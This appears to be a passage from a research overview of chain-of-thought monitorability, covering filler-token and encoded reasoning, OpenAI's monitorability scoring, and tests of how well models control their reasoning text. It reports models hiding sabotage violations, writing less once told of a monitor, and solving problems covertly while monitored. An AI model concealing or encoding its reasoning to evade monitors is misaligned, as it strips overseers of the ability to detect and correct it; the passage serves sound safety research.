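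Paraphrasing can't reword filler tokens such as dots, and replacing them with other filler would usually leave most of the benefit in place. If the model has already settled on its answer before it writes a rationalization, paraphrasing the rationalization won't change the answer.

A developer can strip filler such as dots, counts and repeated questions from the prompt. This does not prevent encoded reasoning, because a coded sentence looks like part of the reasoning. It only partly prevents filler-token computation, because ordinary sentences also provide extra token positions where the model can compute. Forcing the model to write less would leave fewer of these positions, but it would also give the monitor less evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor.

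Reversing a question catches a model that contradicts itself by answering no to both versions. The test misses filler-token computation and encoded reasoning, because hidden steps can still produce consistent answers. For example, a model that adds two atomic numbers while writing only dots, or while writing its steps in a code that readers can't follow, will give the same sum however the question is phrased.

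The best protection against written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer is to rely on the text only for tasks the model can't do without it. But a model that needs the text may still encode its reasoning instead of writing it in plain English. The test that removes the reasoning should also include a run that replaces it with filler tokens, such as dots, because these may be enough for the model to reach the answer.

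Decoding is the only defence that can help against all three failures, but so far it has worked mainly on short, nameable results. For now, a developer worried about all three would have to combine several defences.

### What access each test needs

| What the tester can see or change | Tests this allows |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the written text | Planted hints, reversed questions, legibility grading |
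| A setting that turns reasoning off | The no-text condition |
| The reasoning itself, by supplying text for the model to continue | Paraphrased text, irrelevant text, planted mistakes, truncation |
| The probability of each token | The three log-probability scores of Liu and colleagues |
| The hidden states | Probes, the logit lens, swapping stored states |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has all of this, but using the same kind of model through a company's service can remove some of it. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) had to leave GLM-5.2 out of one analysis because the service they used did not return probabilities for reasoning tokens.

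Outside testers of closed models often lack even the access listed in the first row. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that for some work it received summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and that up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A summary rewords the reasoning, so nobody can use it to look for a code in the original wording. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing, but it had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI also said it had no plans to offer Astra's no-reasoning setting.

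Developers have a reason to withhold reasoning text, because rivals can train their own models on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. The concern is real, but withholding the text means that only the developer, or people it grants special access, can run most of the tests in the table.

### Scoring what a monitor can catch

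All of these tests measure how the model uses the text. In December 2025, OpenAI instead measured how useful the text is to a reader. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, regardless of what makes that easy or hard. The monitor is a language model that may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and answers, or everything.

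The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
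- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

The main score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of clean cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

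Interventions need more care, because a model given a hint might have got the answer right anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint by an estimate of the minimum share the hint caused, and caps the result at 1. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time without a hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the successes. A monitor that attributes 40% of them to the hint scores 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. This rule would give a score of 1 to a monitor that attributed every success to the hint, so it needs a separate check for false alarms.

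OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of 2025 fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers. The weakest result came from a test of whether models reveal that they are going along with a user's mistaken moral judgement. Monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, though two runs are limited evidence.

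The study also suggests two defences. One is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger model that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a monitorability tax. The other is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and give the monitor the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the answer, so the follow-up reasoning was more informative than the answer itself.

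### How well models control their reasoning text

If a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, a monitor that performs well in tests may not work as well when the model is concealing something. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability. Each task pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords.

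The 13 models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to do so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one OLMo model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but acknowledged that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

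The rates had risen by September. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 obeyed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, counting only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In AISI's own test, Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's decreased. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and does not think the architecture caused the increase.

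It found that the increase went along with Astra's greater ability to answer without reasoning. AISI estimates Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. The connection makes sense because a model that doesn't need its text to reach the answer can write whatever the instruction asks for.

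OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. It reports that models can do more without a chain of thought if they predict text better or have certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the text of its chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

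A model that reasons in capital letters when told to shows control over its reasoning without hiding any of it. Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found no single relationship. On physics questions, models that were better at adding to their text or changing its style were easier to monitor, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.55.

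Twelve models are too few to settle this, and most of them scored near the maximum for monitorability on those questions. But it would be sensible to give the ability to leave things out its own score, because it is closer to what an overseer fears. Van Deventer and colleagues also found that low scores partly reflect the stock phrases models use to open their reasoning. The benchmarks may therefore understate how much control a model has later in the text, and the low scores in March were probably less reassuring than they looked.

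### Whether the cause matters to a monitor

Someone who only wants to catch misbehaviour could reasonably ignore the cause. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer. If a model writes "Let's hack" and then cheats, the monitor will catch it even if the model would have cheated without writing that sentence, which the no-text condition would classify as idle. Conversely, a model's answer can depend entirely on a cipher that gives the monitor no evidence. Korbak and colleagues add that faithfulness tests typically use simple question answering, whereas a monitor may have to watch an agent work on a long task.

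The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, but a single score could not show why. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out evidence, and sometimes wrote none. In three environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains from both models, matched for length, so making Astra reason for longer might help there.

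In two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, the gap remained even in long chains. Unfaithful rationalization caused it, and more text of the same kind won't fix it. Comparing the model's answers across altered versions of the prompt would be a better defence.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to honesty. In one sabotage test, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol because Astra's attempts to hide its violations were more conspicuous. OpenAI did not find that Astra intended to conceal them any less.

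The cause also affects how long a good score will last. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor with access only to its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. The perfect score had depended on Astra's tendency to write out its reasoning, which it evidently didn't need to do for the task. A no-text run beforehand could have revealed this risk. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

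Korbak and colleagues recommend both causal tests and direct tests of monitors, and OpenAI's main evidence on steganographic reasoning draws on both. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked Astra to solve them covertly while it worked on software. Astra solved problems, but a monitor that could see everything always detected it. The problems had to require written reasoning, because Astra could have solved easier ones without writing anything for the monitor to detect. However, the monitor was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in ordinary use would not have those instructions.
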